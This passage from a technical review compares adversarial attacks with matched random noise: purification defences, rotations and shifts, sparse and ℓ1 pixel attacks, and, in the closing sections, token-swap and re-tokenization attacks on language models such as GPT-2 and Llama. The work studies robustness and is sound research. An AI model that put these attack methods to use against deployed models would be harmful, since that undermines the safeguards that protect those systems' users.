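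Liu and Wei describe attacks made without knowing the random draws as transfer attacks. With different draws, the same network acts like a different one, and attacks computed for two sets of draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The averaged attack had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the attack for the draws actually used. If each attack consists of a part shared across draws and an unrelated part specific to its own draws, even a perfect average would reach only about 0.29, the square root of 0.08. This estimate is rough because the similarities varied a lot between images, but it suggests that averaging over more draws can't make up for not knowing the ones used.

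To check how much direction matters when length is held constant, they ran a control on the CIFAR-10 classifier without purification. For each of 1,000 images, they took the PGD attack's direction and 100 random directions and blended them as

α · attack + (1 − α) · random

They then rescaled every blend to the same ℓ2 length, so any drop in accuracy as α rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the attack) comes from direction alone. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% while α rose by only about 0.11. A minority of images were close enough to the decision boundary for random directions to cause errors too, and their accuracy fell more gradually.

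Liu and Wei interpret the sharp drop as evidence that the boundary is nearly flat, so that only the component in the attack's direction matters. A flat boundary exactly perpendicular to the attack would give an even sharper drop, with α rising by only 0.01 to 0.02. Probably either the PGD direction was not the shortest route to the boundary or the boundary was curved. Liu and Wei also found that attacks exploit curvature.

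Some accuracy remains even when the attacker knows the draws, because purification makes the attacker's perturbation much smaller before it reaches the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with the draws fixed, purification moved all slightly altered versions of an image to nearly the same place, shrinking their spread from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. It also moved images farther from the clean original, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

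Liu and Wei used this shrinkage to predict accuracy from the perturbation sizes that the classifier could withstand without purification. For three versions of the purifier, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. Two of the predictions were too high, possibly because they had measured the shrinkage with random noise. Their theory implies that perturbations resembling natural variation between images shrink less, so an attacker can choose perturbations that survive purification better than noise does.

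Liu and Wei call only this remaining part genuine robustness and attribute the rest to hidden gradients. This measure is right if the attacker can learn or predict the draws, for example because the defender reuses a random seed, which is why Sharad and colleagues stress that the seed must be unpredictable. If the draws are fresh and secret, no attacker can use the attack in the table's last row, and 23.7% understates robustness to a single attempt. The 59.3% from averaging is only an upper limit, since a better attack might do more damage.

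An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly also gets a new random draw each time. If a perturbation fools the defence in 10% of draws, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one success. Taking a majority vote over many draws, as in randomised smoothing, largely removes this advantage because the defence's answer rarely changes between submissions.

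## Rotations and other changes that are not small pixel noise

An attacker who may only rotate and shift a photograph chooses an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. With only three numbers to choose, a handful of random tries can find many of the network's errors. Random tries almost never do so when the attacker has to set thousands of pixel values independently.

### Choosing an angle and two shifts

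Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 on ImageNet. They filled the empty edges with black and compared four ways of choosing the transformation:

- one random draw from the permitted range;
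- the worst of ten random draws, which is best-of-N noise with N = 10;
- 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three numbers, from a random start;
- a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations, all of which they tried.

Only the gradient search requires the weights. The table gives the remaining accuracy. The last column is for a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ pixel perturbations.

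| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 33.2% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 6.0% |

The grid still raises the error rate 58 percentage points more than one random draw does on CIFAR-10, and 32 points more on ImageNet. But ten random draws close 70% of that gap on CIFAR-10 and about half on ImageNet, and anyone who can submit 775 images can close the rest by running the full grid. An attacker with the weights could run the grid privately, which would save at most 775 queries per image but wouldn't raise the success rate.

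Part of the gap also comes from the size of the rotations. A random draw rotates the image by 15° on average, while the grid includes the full 30°.

The grid can miss errors too. On ImageNet its shifts are 12 pixels apart, so a network that classifies an image correctly at every combination in the grid might still misclassify it at a shift of 6 pixels.

### Why three numbers are so different from 3,072

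Suppose the decision boundary is flat and a random perturbation is twice as long as the shortest attack. In three dimensions, the perturbation crosses the boundary a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten draws succeeds is 94%. In 3,072 dimensions, as with the linear classifier, random draws of that length practically never succeed. Searching a grid is also infeasible there, because trying five settings for each of 3,072 values gives about 10²¹⁴⁷ combinations.

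Rotations and shifts succeed because they can change the pixels a great deal while the picture still looks much the same to a person. An ℓ2 limit small enough for ordinary pixel attacks would rule out most of these changes. Having few parameters doesn't by itself make an attack strong. Under the rule for random subspaces, an attacker limited to three random pixel directions would need a perturbation about 32 times as long as the shortest one that works.

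The number of parameters doesn't fully determine the gap either. When Engstrom and colleagues allowed only shifts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.5% under one random shift and 66.2% under the grid, a gap of 22 points. With rotations alone, the gap was 51 points, although the attacker had only one number to choose instead of two.

Images also vary widely in how many transformations they fail under. If every CIFAR-10 image failed under 39% of draws, ten draws would leave accuracy below 1%, not at 20%. Ten draws rarely find an error on an image that fails under only one transformation in 100, so such images need a much longer search.

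### When the gradient leads nowhere

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a gradient search of 200 steps did about as well as a single random draw. It used far more computation than ten random draws but found far fewer errors. Short steps don't explain this result, since 200 steps of 1% each could cross the whole permitted range.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many local peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. A network can also fail in separate ranges of angles and answer correctly in between. On MNIST the loss has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is of little use to the search.

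The gradient did help on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where using it left accuracy 25 points lower than one random draw did. Adversarial training may have smoothed the loss for rotations as well as for pixel changes. Even on this network, the worst of ten random draws lowered accuracy more than the gradient did.

In the previous section, a white-box attack that did worse than random noise was a sign that a defence might be hiding gradients. Here the networks had no such defence, and the attack did worse because it used a local search on a bumpy loss. An attacker with the weights can avoid this problem by restarting from many points or trying the whole grid.

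### Training on random transformations

Random examples cover three dimensions much better than thousands, so training on random transformations can protect a network in a way that training on pixel noise often can't. On CIFAR-10, training on random transformations raised accuracy under the grid from 2.8% to 58.9%, and training on the worst of ten random transformations at each step raised it to 69.2%. With the worst-of-ten training, accuracy under a single random transformation was 92.4%, so the gap between random and grid accuracy shrank from 58 points to 23.

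On ImageNet, training with random transformations raised accuracy under the grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Accuracy under one random draw rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, so the gap widened slightly. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under the grid to 52.8%. Engstrom and colleagues then added a majority vote over several random transformations of the submitted image and reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

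Protection against pixel changes did not carry over to rotations. An MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training had 1.2% accuracy under the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Cropping doesn't explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable. When Engstrom and colleagues put a wide black border around the images so that no part was lost, the grid still reduced their accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

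A different approach is to design the network to tolerate shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer meant to respond consistently even when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel. Under worst-case shifts on ImageNet, the model was more accurate than several other vision transformers.

### Changing a few pixels

Five numbers describe an attack that changes only one pixel: two coordinates and three colour values. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) introduced a one-pixel attack that needs no gradients. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the attack starts with 400 candidate pixels and changes their five numbers at random. It keeps a new candidate if the network's probabilities show that it does better than the old one. The survey reports success on 71% of the tested images across three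 networks.

The number of combinations grows quickly with more pixels, but a gradient doesn't always beat random search. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compared attacks that could change up to ten pixels of an image from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. One network, trained against sparse attacks, was 67.0% accurate without an attack. The better of two versions of a white-box gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 56.8%. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, reduced it to 41.6%.

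On another network, trained with a smoothed loss, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 54.4% and 54.3%. The white-box attacker therefore probably did 15 points worse on the unsmoothed network because that network's gradients were misleading, as with rotations.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but a sparse attacker may turn a pixel from black to white. A pixel with a large predicted effect may do little when it changes that much. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that the pixels with the highest predicted gains are unreliable on robust ImageNet networks, and that a pixel's contribution once it is part of the attack is often a much better guide. The paper's attack uses the gradient to propose which pixels to add or drop, and the measured loss to decide whether to keep each change.

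### Spreading an ℓ1 budget

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an input. The best attack on a linear classifier under this limit changes only one input value, which an attacker can easily find by trial and error. If attacks on deep networks also depended on a few large changes, an attacker might have fewer possibilities to search.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping the change to any single value. They kept the total budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, and tightened the cap from 64/255 to 2/255. They ran three white-box attacks on each of six ordinary networks, for 18 combinations. Each attack had to satisfy both limits at every step, so it could move any change that exceeded the cap to other pixels.

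In each of the 18 combinations, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. The tightest caps that did so preserved a median of 97%, while typically reducing the largest change to any value by 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

The cap makes the attack much harder to guess. Without it, an attacker could use up an ImageNet budget of 20 by changing as few as 20 values from one end of the range to the other. With a cap of 4/255, using the whole budget means changing at least 1,275 values, each in a direction that helps the attack. An attacker can use the weights to find those directions, but could also find them gradually through queries.

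Clipping a finished attack to fit the cap worked much less well than searching within the cap. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, an attack called FMN succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within the cap. When Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and clipped the result afterwards, it succeeded on only 4%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, so the attack can't make up for the loss elsewhere.

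Adversarially trained networks varied more. For two vision transformers with ℓ∞ adversarial training, one attack met the 95% standard only without a cap. The results also depended on how well each attack searched. On an ordinary vision transformer, one attack's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations.

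Shirian and colleagues ran seven control tests, but none used random perturbations, so their results don't measure the gap between attack and noise. A suitable control would shuffle each finished perturbation's changes among the pixels and randomize their signs, which would keep the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes the same before clipping to the valid range. The gap would probably be wide, since an ℓ1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 averages only a third of an 8-bit step per value. The control would still be useful for showing whether tightening the cap changes the gap.

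### Swapping words

Text has no equivalent of a tiny change in brightness. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker has to replace, insert or remove whole tokens. To compare an attack with random changes of the same size, researchers can measure size by the number of tokens changed or by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These measures can disagree, because one replacement may be much farther from the original token than another.

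Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, matched their attack and control on the number and positions of changed tokens. For the attack, they picked positions at random in 300 passages and used the model's gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each position. They tried all 50 and kept the one that raised the loss most. For the control, they put a random token at every position the attack had changed.

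The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so it is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, had a loss of 3.92 on the unaltered passages. The table gives the loss after up to 5% or 30% of the tokens were changed, and includes results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent model.

| Model | Random, 5% | Attack, 5% | Random, 30% | Attack, 30% |
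|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The attack did better than random swaps on all six models that Chan and colleagues tested, but its advantage was far smaller than that of attacks on images. On GPT-2, it raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random swaps did at either rate. One reason is that swapping in a random token is already a large change and often ruins the sentence. The attack also chose only the replacements, not the positions, so a stronger attack might widen the gap.

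Most of the advantage on GPT-2 seems to have come from trying the candidates rather than from the gradient. At the 30% rate, when the shortlist contained only the gradient's top choice, the loss was 8.91, which is 0.39 above the random control. With 50 candidates, it was 2.51 above the control. The comparison is approximate, because the attack skips swaps that don't raise the loss and may have changed fewer tokens with the shorter list. Chan and colleagues did not run the test that would show how much the gradient adds, in which an attacker tries 50 random tokens at each position using only the model's outputs.

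The loss may also exaggerate the damage. Chan and colleagues' definition appears to include the replaced tokens in the average, so an attack can raise the loss just by choosing tokens the model finds unlikely. They also measured how much of the model's generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On that measure, the attack exceeded random swaps by 0.06 to 0.08 at the 5% rate and by only 0.03 to 0.07 at 30%. They did not match the embedding distances of the attack's swaps and the random ones, and the gradient method may favour replacements that are farther from the original tokens.

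*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) found a modest difference between random and optimised insertions when it tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Random insertions succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the paper's optimised ones. This is weaker evidence about the gap, because the comparison doesn't establish that the two kinds of insertion were equal in size.

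An attacker can change how text is split into tokens without changing any characters. A model normally receives "revolution" as one token, but it can also receive it as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of such a change by the number of extra splits. With three random splits per original token, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on questions about the letters in words. On six general multiple-choice tests, it fell by about one to five points.

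The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so an attacker can't try them all. Steger and colleagues used an attack that changes a few splits at a time and keeps those that most favour a wrong answer. This requires the model's scores but not its gradient. Training on random splits generated by an existing method protected models against other random splits, but much less well against the attack. Sampling the training splits more evenly from all possible splits gave better protection.
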